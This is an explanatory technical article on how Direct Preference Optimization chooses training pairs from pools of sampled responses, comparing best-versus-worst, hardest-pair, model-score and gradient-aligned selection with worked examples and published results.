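# One extreme pair or all pairs: how DPO-style training uses several responses to the same prompt

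## How DPO learns from a pair, and why one prompt yields many pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one preferred and one rejected, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers use DPO late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Comparisons are useful at this point because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one.

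The older way to learn from comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single, much simpler loss function can do the work of both steps. Classic RLHF keeps four models in memory and DPO keeps two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. According to the textbook, DPO gives slightly worse results than reinforcement learning but is still widely used because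 it is simple.

DPO trains on pairs of responses, but the pipelines that supply its data usually sample several responses to each prompt and score all of them. Six responses to one prompt can form up to fifteen pairs, so someone has to choose which pairs to train on.

### From a model of choice to a loss

DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. The model gives every item a hidden score, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. For two responses with rewards r₁ and r₂:

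P(response 1 beats response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on a different scale, and the Plackett-Luce model extends it from pairs to whole rankings.

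In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), averaged over the comparisons. DPO uses the same loss but computes the rewards differently.

The change starts from the goal of the reinforcement learning stage, which is to earn a high expected reward while paying a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a fixed reference model. (The reference is normally the fine-tuned model as it stood before preference training.) This problem has an exact solution. If π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, the best model is

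π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

So the ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the results sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless, but Rafailov and colleagues found that they could avoid it. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

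The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the term cancels. The remaining part is the response's implicit score, computed with the model in training, π_θ, in place of the ideal one:

s(y) = β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

With β = 0.5, an implicit score of 1.0 means that training has made the response about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model. A score of −0.5 means that it is now only 0.37 times as likely. The difference between the two implicit scores in a pair is the policy margin, and the DPO loss for that pair is

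L = −log σ(m), where m = s(preferred) − s(rejected)

Z(x) cancels for any two responses to the same prompt, so the derivation gives no reason to favour one pair over another. The original DPO pipeline, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, samples exactly two responses per prompt, so there was no choice of pair to make.

### The weight inside the gradient

Training lowers the loss in small steps along its gradient. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the chain rule then gives the gradient for one pair:

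∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π_θ(preferred|x) − ∇ log π_θ(rejected|x)]

The bracket sets the direction of the step, which raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) scales the step. This weight is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, where the model clearly favours the preferred response, 0.5 at a margin of zero, and about 0.95 at a margin of −3, where the model clearly favours the rejected one. DPO therefore automatically gives more weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly. This appears to matter in practice, since Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without the weight.

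Training usually starts from the reference model, where every implicit score is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weights diverge only as training updates the model, and they keep changing as it continues.

The weight also doesn't depend on the size of the reward scores. Suppose a judge gave one pair of responses 9 and 1, and another pair 6 and 4. Standard DPO uses these scores only to decide which response in each pair is preferred, so the two pairs get the same weight when their policy margins are equal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as DPO treating every pair equally. That is true of the labels, but the gradient weights differ between pairs once training is under way.

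The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit scores, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one drops further. The same textbook treats this as one of DPO's core problems.

### Where a pool comes from, and how many pairs it holds

A candidate pool is the set of all responses sampled for one prompt. Language models choose each word partly at random, so asking the same question several times gives different answers. The answers may come from the model in training, other models, or both. A reward model or a judge (a second language model with instructions for grading) can then score them. For mathematics and similar tasks, a program can score them by checking the final answer.

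Some pipelines build the pool once, before training starts, while others rebuild it during training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies the second kind, online DPO. At each iteration, it samples M new responses per prompt from the current model, forms candidate pairs from them, and then applies a selection rule. Its experiments keep the prompts, the starting model and the training budget fixed, and vary only the selection rule and the judge.

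The number of pairs in a pool depends on how the scores are interpreted. If they rank every response, each response can be paired with every other, so K responses give K(K−1)/2 pairs. Four responses give 6 pairs and sixteen give 120. OpenAI's InstructGPT project collected rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, or 6 to 36 pairs, although it used them to train a reward model rather than for DPO. Ties reduce the number of pairs, because when two responses have the same score, neither is preferred. Ties are common when a judge grades in whole numbers from 1 to 10.

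The alternative is to split the pool into P preferred and N rejected responses and ignore any order within each group. This gives P × N cross pairs, each with one response from each group. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) makes the split in two ways. For general instructions, it puts the responses with the highest reward scores in one group and those with the lowest in the other, then discards the scores. With eight responses in each group, there are 64 cross pairs. For mathematics, it separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so the groups can be very uneven. A pool of sixteen responses with two correct answers has 28 cross pairs, while a pool of sixteen correct answers has none, so DPO can't learn from it.

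The literature uses "all pairs" for both counts. The All-Pairs loss that Leng and colleagues test averages over the P × N cross pairs. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which compares K strategies for solving a problem, all-pairs sampling means all K(K−1)/2 combinations, and the alternative is to match the best strategy against each of the other K−1. For sixteen responses, half preferred and half rejected, the second meaning adds 56 pairs, each comparing two preferred responses or two rejected ones. A result about one kind of "all pairs" need not hold for the other.

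### Six responses, nine cross pairs

In an invented example, a judge has scored six responses from 1 to 10, and a cut-off between 4 and 6 divides them into two groups. Training is partly complete, so the implicit scores have moved away from zero.

| Response | Group | Reward score | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | preferred | 9 | 1.0 |
| B | preferred | 8 | 0.2 |
| C | preferred | 6 | −0.5 |
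| D | rejected | 4 | 0.4 |
| E | rejected | 3 | −0.3 |
| F | rejected | 1 | −1.2 |

The model has learned part of the judge's ordering. It correctly gives A the highest implicit score and F the lowest, but it scores D, a rejected response, above both B and C. For each of the nine pairs, the policy margin is the chosen response's implicit score minus the rejected response's, and the weight is σ(−margin). The reward gap is the difference between the judge's scores for the two responses.

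| Pair (preferred–rejected) | Reward gap | Policy margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 8 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| B–F | 7 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| A–E | 6 | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| C–F | 5 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| A–D | 5 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| B–E | 5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| B–D | 4 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| C–E | 3 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| C–D | 2 | −0.9 | 0.71 |

Three pairs have negative margins, meaning the model currently orders them wrongly, and these pairs get the largest weights. C–D gets about seven times the weight of A–F. The weight is only a multiplier, so how far the model's parameters move also depends on the text of the two responses. The weights in this table rise steadily as the reward gaps shrink, but that pattern comes from the numbers chosen. In a real pool, a model can be badly wrong about a pair with a large reward gap.

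Ranking the whole pool would add six pairs to these nine: A–B, A–C and B–C among the preferred responses, and D–E, D–F and E–F among the rejected. The model already orders all six correctly, with weights between 0.17 and 0.33. Some would be odd to train on, such as E–F, where the judge scored the "preferred" response 3 out of 10.

### Select one pair or aggregate many

A developer with this pool can train on a single pair and discard the rest. The usual pick is the best-versus-worst pair, here A–F. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a different way to choose one pair from a pool, calls this the conventional method.

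The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example from LLM-jp, an organisation in Japan that builds openly documented language models. The developers sampled four responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model and had a judge model, gpt-oss-120b, score them. For most prompts, the judge rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If several responses tied for last place, the developers kept up to two of them, so a prompt could supply two pairs. They dropped a helpfulness prompt unless its best response scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. They also removed pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

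This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of the two LLM-jp-4 models and 144,131 for the larger. DPO on these pairs, with β = 0.5, was the last stage of training, and the developers used no reinforcement learning. When the judge gave four responses four different scores, the recipe discarded five of the six possible pairs.

Other teams use much the same method. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, trained models to rephrase self-blaming explanations of bad events. They paired the candidates with the highest and lowest evaluator scores, and required a gap of at least 0.5 on a five-point scale. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also drew four candidates per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, but added rules about which candidates were eligible, including one that the preferred response must have the longer final answer.

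The other option is to aggregate many pairs from the pool in the same training step. A plain average over the nine cross pairs gives each pair its weight in the table, divided by nine. C–D then has the most influence and A–F the least, whereas a best-versus-worst rule trains on A–F alone. Other losses fall between these two, keeping the whole pool but shifting more of the weight onto some pairs. Some multiply each pair's loss by a factor based on its reward gap, and others merge the candidates through a log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation of the maximum.

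## Two meanings of the most extreme pair

The "most extreme pair" in a pool can mean two things. For a best-versus-worst rule, it is the pair with the largest reward gap, so the choice depends only on the reward scores. It can also mean the hardest pair, which consists of the preferred response with the lowest likelihood under the model and the rejected response with the highest. Here the scores (or a correctness check) only determine which responses count as preferred, and the model's likelihoods determine which two are paired.

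In the six-response example, best-versus-worst picks A–F, which has the largest reward gap and the smallest gradient weight, 0.10. The hardest-pair rule, using implicit scores in place of likelihoods, picks C–D, which has the smallest reward gap and the largest weight, 0.71. It can find this pair without comparing all nine, because the smallest margin is always between the lowest-scoring preferred response and the highest-scoring rejected one.

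Criticism of one rule therefore may not apply to the other. One objection to A–F could be that the model has little left to learn from it, which is plainly untrue of C–D. An objection to C–D could be that the judge barely separated the two responses, scoring them 6 and 4, and may have ranked them in the wrong order. That is much less of a worry for A–F, with scores of 9 and 1.

### The hardest-pair rule in RoseRAG

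*RoseRAG* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the hardest-pair rule for small models that do retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system retrieves passages for a question and the model answers with those passages in its prompt. Some of the passages are irrelevant, and they easily mislead models with only one or two billion parameters.

To make preferred responses, Liu and colleagues give the model the question, the passages and the correct answer, and ask for an explanation of at most four sentences. They then have the model answer the question from its own explanation, and keep the explanation only if the answer is right. The rejected responses come from the same model answering in the ordinary way, without seeing the correct answer. This yields n preferred and m rejected responses for each prompt x, and the rule picks one of each:

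preferred: y_w* = argmin over i of P_θ(y_wⁱ | x)

rejected: y_l* = argmax over j of P_θ(y_lʲ | x)

Argmin picks the preferred response with the smallest probability, and argmax picks the rejected response with the largest. The formulas use plain likelihoods, whereas DPO's margin uses implicit scores, which are all zero before training and so couldn't separate the candidates. But the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words, so longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. As written, the rule therefore favors long preferred responses and short rejected ones.

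P_θ here is the model before preference training, so the pair is selected before the first training step and stays fixed as the model changes. Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *RIMS* that the chosen pair may not remain the most informative one, and propose a smooth version of the rule that they recompute at every step. In the six-response example, suppose training on C–D raises C's implicit score to 0.6 and lowers D's to −0.5, while the other scores don't change. The hardest pair is now B–E, but training continues on C–D under a fixed selection.

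For most of their experiments, Liu and colleagues train with a relative of DPO called ORPO, which needs no reference model:

L = L_SFT + β · [−log σ(log(odds(y_w*) / odds(y_l*)))], where odds(y) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

L_SFT is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response. It is a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, added to raise the likelihood of preferred responses directly.

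The full method did well on questions that require combining several facts. On the HotPotQA test, Qwen2.5-1.5B matched the reference answer exactly on 34.8% of questions with this method, against 31.2% with the best competing method. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the figures were 31.6% and 23.6%. With Llama-3.2-1B and gemma-2-2b, the method beat the best competitor by 4.4 to 8.2 points on the same two tests. Tian and colleagues, three of whom also worked on RoseRAG, later reran the method on four tests with two models. It beat the older methods in seven of the eight comparisons, although some scores differed from the original ones by several points.

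These gains come from the whole recipe, including the filtered explanations. To isolate the selection rule, Liu and colleagues varied how they chose each side of the pair and measured exact matches on HotPotQA with Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Rejected response | Preferred: no selection | Preferred: least likely | Preferred: most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 30.6 | 33.2 | 27.6 |
| Least likely | 29.0 | 33.2 | 26.6 |
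| Most likely | 33.0 | 34.8 | 28.8 |

Training on the hardest pair gives the best score, 8.2 points above the easiest pair, which gives the worst. The test has 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The difference between hardest and easiest is therefore fairly convincing, but the hardest pair's 4.2-point gain over no selection is less so.

The choice of preferred response matters more than the choice of rejected one. Switching from the most likely preferred response to the least likely adds about 6 points in every row, while switching from the least likely rejected response to the most likely adds between 1.6 and 4. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the NLL term, which applies only to the preferred response. If they are right, part of the benefit comes from supervised training on correct explanations that the model was unlikely to produce, rather than from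 hard comparisons. Plain DPO has no NLL term, and the other losses they tried (RPO, CPO, and SimPO with fine-tuning) all include one, so the result may not carry over to plain DPO.

The experiment also doesn't compare the hardest pair with the best-versus-worst pair. RoseRAG's data has two groups of responses and no reward scores within them, so none of the preferred responses is ranked best.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem to support their rule. They model each response as a number. Preferred responses equal a centre f_w plus random noise, and rejected ones equal a lower centre f_l plus noise. The noise is exponential, so it is never negative and small values are the most likely. Under this assumption, the least likely preferred response has the highest number, and the most likely rejected response has the lowest. The hardest pair is therefore also the furthest apart, so the theorem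 can't be used to distinguish between the two meanings of "extreme". The proof also has a gap. It shows that a ratio moves in the right direction for more than half of random draws, but this doesn't imply its conclusion that the total probability of good responses must rise.

### Where the idea comes from, and how it fails

The hardest-pair rule descends from hard-negative mining in metric learning, a branch of machine learning. Metric learning trains a model to map items to points in a space, so that similar items land close together. One major use is in computer vision, where the items are images and pictures of the same person should land close together. A common method there uses triplets: an anchor image a, a positive image p of the same person, and a negative image n of someone else. With D for distance and m here for a fixed margin, the loss is

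L = max(0, m + D(a,p) − D(a,n))

The network soon gets most triplets right, and they then teach it nothing. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, proposed a fix called batch-hard. It draws a few images each of several randomly chosen people, then gives every anchor its farthest positive and nearest negative within that batch:

L = max(0, m + max over p of D(a,p) − min over n of D(a,n))

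The farthest positive corresponds to the least likely preferred response, and the nearest negative to the most likely rejected one. Unlike RoseRAG, batch-hard repeats the selection at every step, using the current network.

Hermans and colleagues compared the options on a dataset of pedestrian images, using mean average precision, a retrieval score out of 100. At a margin of 0.2, random triplets scored 41.7, all the triplets in a batch 60.5, and batch-hard 65.3. They suspected that the many triplets with zero loss were diluting the average. Averaging only the triplets with nonzero loss raised the all-triplets score to 64.3, which removed most of batch-hard's advantage. They also replaced max(0, x) with ln(1 + eˣ), which has the same form as DPO's −log σ and never reaches exactly zero. Batch-hard then scored 65.8 and all triplets 61.0. Batch-hard is still used, for example in *Privacy-Preserving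 Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026), to recognise people filmed from above.

A well-known problem with hard selection, however, is that an example can look hard because its label is wrong rather than because the network is. *FaceNet* (2015), an influential face-recognition paper, warned that mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the hardest positives and negatives. It also reported that choosing the hardest negatives early in training could make the model collapse. It instead used "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still within the margin. These gave better results than random or hardest negatives, according to *Improved Embeddings with Easy Positive Triplet Mining* (2019).

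Hermans and colleagues saw the same instability when they searched beyond the batch for hard triplets. The method scored 61.4 at a margin of 0.2, but training got stuck at margins of 0.1 and 0.5, with scores of 16.6 and 32.0. They argue that batch-hard avoids this because the hardest images in a small random batch are only moderately hard relative to the whole dataset.

A pool of only a few responses should also give the hardest-pair rule some of the same protection. But if a good response lands in the rejected group by mistake, the model may well assign it a high probability, and the rule will tend to select it. RoseRAG seems vulnerable to this because Liu and colleagues describe a filter for the preferred explanations but no check that the rejected responses are wrong. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 27.2% of the HotPotQA test questions correctly in the ordinary way, so a fair number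 of its "rejected" responses may contain the right answer.

### When the model's own scores supply the labels

A third rule appears in work on personalised DPO, which trains a model to write as a particular user would. Datasets for this often contain one real text per prompt and no preference labels, so the methods DICE and CoPE sample a pool of responses and compute each one's implicit score. They treat the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. This rule is often called "most likely against least likely", although the methods measure likelihood relative to the reference model.

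In the example this gives A–F, the same as best-versus-worst, but only because the model and the judge happen to rank the same responses first and last. Without A, the model's top-ranked response would be D, and the rule would train the model to prefer a response that the judge scored 4 out of 10. Like the hardest-pair rule, this rule depends on the model, but it picks the pair with the widest policy margin instead of the narrowest.

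Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* that the rule's pairs are often so easy to tell apart that the model learns little from them, and that nothing connects the model's own scores to what the user wants. Training can then succeed by DPO's measure while the writing gets worse.

### Selecting by gradient alignment

Their alternative is to choose the pair whose DPO update should raise the expected reward score the most. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the reward scores of the two responses, and g⁺ and g⁻ the gradients of their log-likelihoods. A DPO step moves the model in the direction β · σ(−m) · (g⁺ − g⁻), where m is again the policy margin. Jin and colleagues use the same two responses to estimate the direction that raises the expected reward. Their estimate is q⁺g⁺ + q⁻g⁻, which leaves out correction factors that stay close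 to 1 while the model has changed little. The dot product of the two directions approximates how much a small DPO step improves the expected reward.

Computing it exactly for every pair would be too expensive. Jin and colleagues therefore assume that g⁺ and g⁻ are roughly perpendicular and have the same squared length C, which leaves

improvement ≈ C · β · σ(−m) · (q⁺ − q⁻)

C and β are the same for every pair, so the rule picks the pair with the largest product of gradient weight and reward gap. In the example, A–F scores 0.80 because the model has already learned it. C–D scores 1.42, limited by its small reward gap. The rule picks B–D, which scores 2.20 because the judge rates the two responses far apart (8 against 4) and the model ranks them in the wrong order.

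The assumption of perpendicular gradients is least likely to hold when two responses share much of their wording. Jin and colleagues show that choosing pairs from a pool biases their estimate of the reward gradient, and they don't claim that every selected pair improves the model overall. If the model used for selection is the same as the reference, every policy margin is zero and the rule reduces to best-versus-worst selection.

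They tested the rule on LLaMA2-7B with pools of ten responses. The reward score was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the text the user really wrote. Every preference method started from the same fine-tuned model and trained for five epochs with standard DPO, so the methods differed only in how they built their pairs. For DICE and CoPE, Jin and colleagues kept only the pair construction and left out other parts of the original methods. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which count single words, on test data from four writing tasks:

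| Method | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| DPO, user's text against a random response | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| CoPE | 0.236 | 0.392 | 0.112 | 0.341 |
| DICE | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| Best-versus-worst | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| Gradient-aligned | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

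Gradient alignment comes first or ties for first on every task, but its lead over best-versus-worst is at most 0.003 except on headlines, where it is 0.013. On book reviews, best-versus-worst is slightly ahead on the two other reported metrics. Most of the improvement over DICE and CoPE therefore comes from using an outside score at all, and the gradient weight adds little.

Even that improvement is partly to be expected, because Jin and colleagues used ROUGE both to select pairs and to evaluate the models, while the DICE and CoPE rules did not use the user's text to choose pairs. GPT-5's ratings of sample abstracts also generally favoured the two ROUGE-based rules, but they covered only five prompts.

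By default, the method selects its pairs once, before DPO begins. Jin and colleagues also tried generating new responses and selecting new pairs after each epoch, but found no clear advantage.

| Rule | What it reads | Pair in the example | Does the choice change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst | Reward scores | A–F | No, unless the pipeline samples a new pool |
| Hardest pair | Preferred/rejected labels and the model's likelihoods | C–D | Not in RoseRAG, which uses the initial model; it would if recomputed |
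| Most likely against least likely | The model's implicit scores | A–F | Only if the pipeline rebuilds its pairs with a newer model |
| Gradient-aligned | Reward scores and policy margins | B–D | Not by default; selecting again each epoch is optional |

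## Why pipelines keep only the best and worst response

Supporters of best-versus-worst selection can argue that a wide reward gap makes the preference label more likely to be right, that the best and worst samples suit a model meant to imitate best-of-N sampling, and that training on one pair per prompt takes little compute. Each argument has some merit but depends on conditions that real pipelines only partly meet.

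### Wide gaps and correct labels

Reward models and judges often rank two similar responses in the wrong order. The preference models trained in *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) matched human choices on 72.5% of test pairs for summaries of Reddit posts, 66.9% for helpfulness and 71.4% for harmlessness. A pipeline that drew two responses and used such a model to rank them would mislabel a sizeable share of its pairs.

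Their remedy is to draw many responses and keep only the best and the worst. (The name merges "worst" and "best".) They used the resulting pairs to train better reward models, and they offer a theorem in support. Let P_θ be the probability that the existing preference model gives to one response beating another, and P* the true probability. If the two never differ by more than ε on any pair, then as the pool grows

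P*(best beats worst) ≥ 1 − 2ε

Some pair of responses has a true probability close to 1, so the model must give that pair at least 1 − ε. The selected pair is the one the model is most confident about, so it also gets at least 1 − ε, and its true probability is at least 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the label is right at least 80% of the time. With ε = 0.25, the guarantee falls to 50%, which is the same as chance.

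The weak point is that the bound must hold for "any pair", including pairs with the strangest responses in a large pool. A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong by any amount on those responses.

The experiments are more encouraging. On the Reddit task, Pace and colleagues started from a reward model trained on half of the human comparisons, then added machine-labelled pairs. Each pair came from a pool of 64 responses, except for the plain pairs, where the model labelled only two samples. The last column gives the win rate, measured with a separate preference model, of each reward model's pick from 64 responses against a single ordinary response.

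| Added pairs | Agreement with human labels (%) | Win rate of its pick (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Two samples, labelled by the model | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Best against a random response | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Best against worst | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Only the best-versus-worst pairs improved both measures. Pace and colleagues also checked label accuracy with GPT-4 and found that it rose as the pool of responses grew. They warned that using a very large pool could exploit the scorer's flaws, but saw no sign of this with 64 responses.

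These results concern reward models, which are meant to rank responses correctly. DPO trains the model that writes the responses, and that model can learn little from a pair even when the pair is labelled correctly.

### Selecting for the scorer's errors

The response with the highest of many noisy scores tends to be good, but its score also tends to be too high. Suppose each reward score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For two random responses, the one with the higher score has the higher true quality 75% of the time, which is fairly close to the accuracy of the models above.

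In a pool of sixteen responses, the top score is on average 2.5 above the mean and the bottom score 2.5 below it. Half of each distance comes from quality and half from scoring error, so the reward gap averages 5.0 while the true difference in quality averages only 2.5. Standard DPO doesn't use the size of the gap, only the label for which response is better, and that label is still right about 99% of the time.

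Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose instead that 1% of responses have some feature, such as impressive formatting, that earns them the top score regardless of their quality. A pool of four contains at least one such response 4% of the time, a pool of 64 does 47% of the time, and a pool of 400 does 98% of the time. When one is present, the best-versus-worst rule makes it the preferred response. Two responses drawn at random would include one only 2% of the time. The condition in the West-of-N theorem rules out this situation.

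A scorer can also become less useful as the model improves. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) had a scorer pick one of sixteen answers to each grade-school mathematics problem. To succeed, an answer had to box its final result and meet a second condition. Before DPO, a random answer succeeded 30.2% of the time and the scorer's pick 73.4%, while 87.2% of pools contained at least one success. After DPO, a random answer succeeded 64.7% of the time and the scorer's pick 67.3%, while 93.3% of pools contained a success. The scorer's share of the possible improvement over a random pick fell from 76% to 9%. By then 98% of answers had the boxed format, up from 42%, so checking the format could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. A pipeline that draws new pools from each new version of its model but keeps the old scorer runs the same risk.

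### Imitating best-of-N sampling

Best-of-n sampling improves a model's answers without training by drawing n responses and returning the one with the highest reward score. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that the method is hard to beat when judged by that same score. Its win rate against a single response from the reference model is n/(n + 1), or 89% for n = 8, because the single response wins only if it is the best of all n + 1.

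Gui and colleagues compare best-of-N's win rate with the highest that any model could reach while drifting equally far from the reference model. They measure drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-N, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Best-of-N falls short of the optimum by less than one percentage point at n = 2, and by even less for larger n. Its drawback is that it must generate n responses for every answer, so they train a model to imitate it.

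Let Q(y) be the share of the reference model's responses that have a lower reward than y. Best-of-N then produces y with probability

n · Q(y)^(n−1) · π_ref(y|x)

Under this distribution, the log-ratio to the reference is higher for the best response in a pool than for the worst, by (n − 1) · [log Q(best) − log Q(worst)]. The average of this difference is

T = (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

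which is about 18.1 for n = 8. The training loss is the squared distance between T and the difference the model currently shows. It is a version of IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls the margin towards a fixed target. Gui and colleagues add an NLL term on the best response, because the squared loss, like DPO's, can fall while both responses become less likely.

The argument assumes that the responses come from the reference model and that no two have the same reward. A judge that grades in whole numbers breaks the second assumption. More importantly, standard DPO has no target such as T, and its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The result therefore supports best-versus-worst pairs when used with a different loss.

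The reasoning also has two gaps. First, T is an average over pools, whereas the loss pushes every pair towards the same value. For n = 2, the model that minimises the squared loss has probabilities proportional to e^(2Q) · π_ref, while best-of-two has probabilities proportional to Q · π_ref. The practical difference is small, with win rates of 65.7% and 66.7% respectively. Second, the derivation gives no specific reason to use the worst response, since the same calculation gives a target for any two ranks. For the best response against the runner-up, the target is exactly 1.

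Gui and colleagues tested the method on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and up to eight responses per prompt. The same reward model ranked the responses and scored the results. Supervised training on the best responses alone barely helped, but adding the worst ones helped a great deal. DPO on the same best and worst responses gave a worse trade-off between win rate and drift. The DPO and IPO runs that matched the new method's win rate changed the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling the length of its responses. These results are good evidence for including a rejected response and for the combined loss, but Gui and colleagues did not test other pairs from the same pool.

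### What one pair saves

With one pair per prompt, DPO processes two responses. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so a simple implementation that handled each pair separately would process 240 responses, counting repeats.

Keeping one pair saves more when people supply the labels. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as a decision about how to spend a limited labelling budget. In most of the pipelines considered here, however, a reward model or judge scores every response before selection begins. Keeping one pair then reduces the compute needed for training, but not the compute needed to generate and score the responses.

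*BEACON* (2025) instead aims to reduce sampling. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the usual method draws sixteen responses per prompt in each round of DPO. BEACON applies a stopping rule to each prompt, so the number of responses can vary, then pairs the best and worst of those drawn.

### Changing the pair and keeping the pool

The most direct test of the rule holds the pool of responses fixed and varies which pair is used for training. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did this with two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one fine-tuned by the team and one instruction-tuned by the developer. The team scored the responses with the reward model ArmoRM and tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed baseline model. The main measure is a win rate corrected for the judge's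 tendency to favor long answers.

The first experiments applied the usual rule, which pairs the best response with the worst, to larger and larger pools of responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 23.8% before DPO, 31.9% with two responses per prompt, 45.2% with five and 46.9% with twenty. Its score then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other models also stopped improving consistently once their pools grew beyond five responses.

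Next, they drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the reward scores. They picked out seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each model. The pair (μ + 2σ, μ − 2σ) was the best in most cases, and it brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 48.2%. A partial repeat with 400 responses per prompt gave these win rates for the same model:

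| Rejected response | Preferred: highest score | Preferred: near μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| Near μ − σ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| Near μ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| Near μ + σ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.42 | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should lie near μ − 2σ. With 805 questions, though, each score in the table has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the results don't clearly separate μ − 2σ from μ − σ. Performance is similar across a broad range of rejected responses, but it drops by seven points or more when the rejected response is the very lowest. It is worse still when the gap between the preferred and rejected responses is very small. The choice of preferred response seems to matter less, since replacing the highest-scoring response with one near μ + 2σ makes little difference as long as the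 rejected response is well chosen. This is evidence against over-scored top responses being the main cause of the decline.

Their explanation is that the gap between the highest and lowest scores keeps growing with the pool size n, roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), until the loss is almost flat and the model overfits to outliers. The training loss was lowest on best-versus-worst pairs, which suggests that they were easy for the model. But the derivation wrongly uses the reward scores in the DPO loss instead of the implicit scores. A large reward gap doesn't flatten the loss by itself, because every policy margin starts at zero.

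The change in the gap also seems too small to explain the result. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 lies about 2.7σ below the mean, only 0.7σ beyond the recommended point of μ − 2σ. Yet in a further test with 200 responses, moving the rejected response from that point to the minimum cut the win rate from 48.1% to 43.1%. The lowest-scoring response may often be broken in some unusual way, and so would teach the model little beyond avoiding a mistake it almost never makes.

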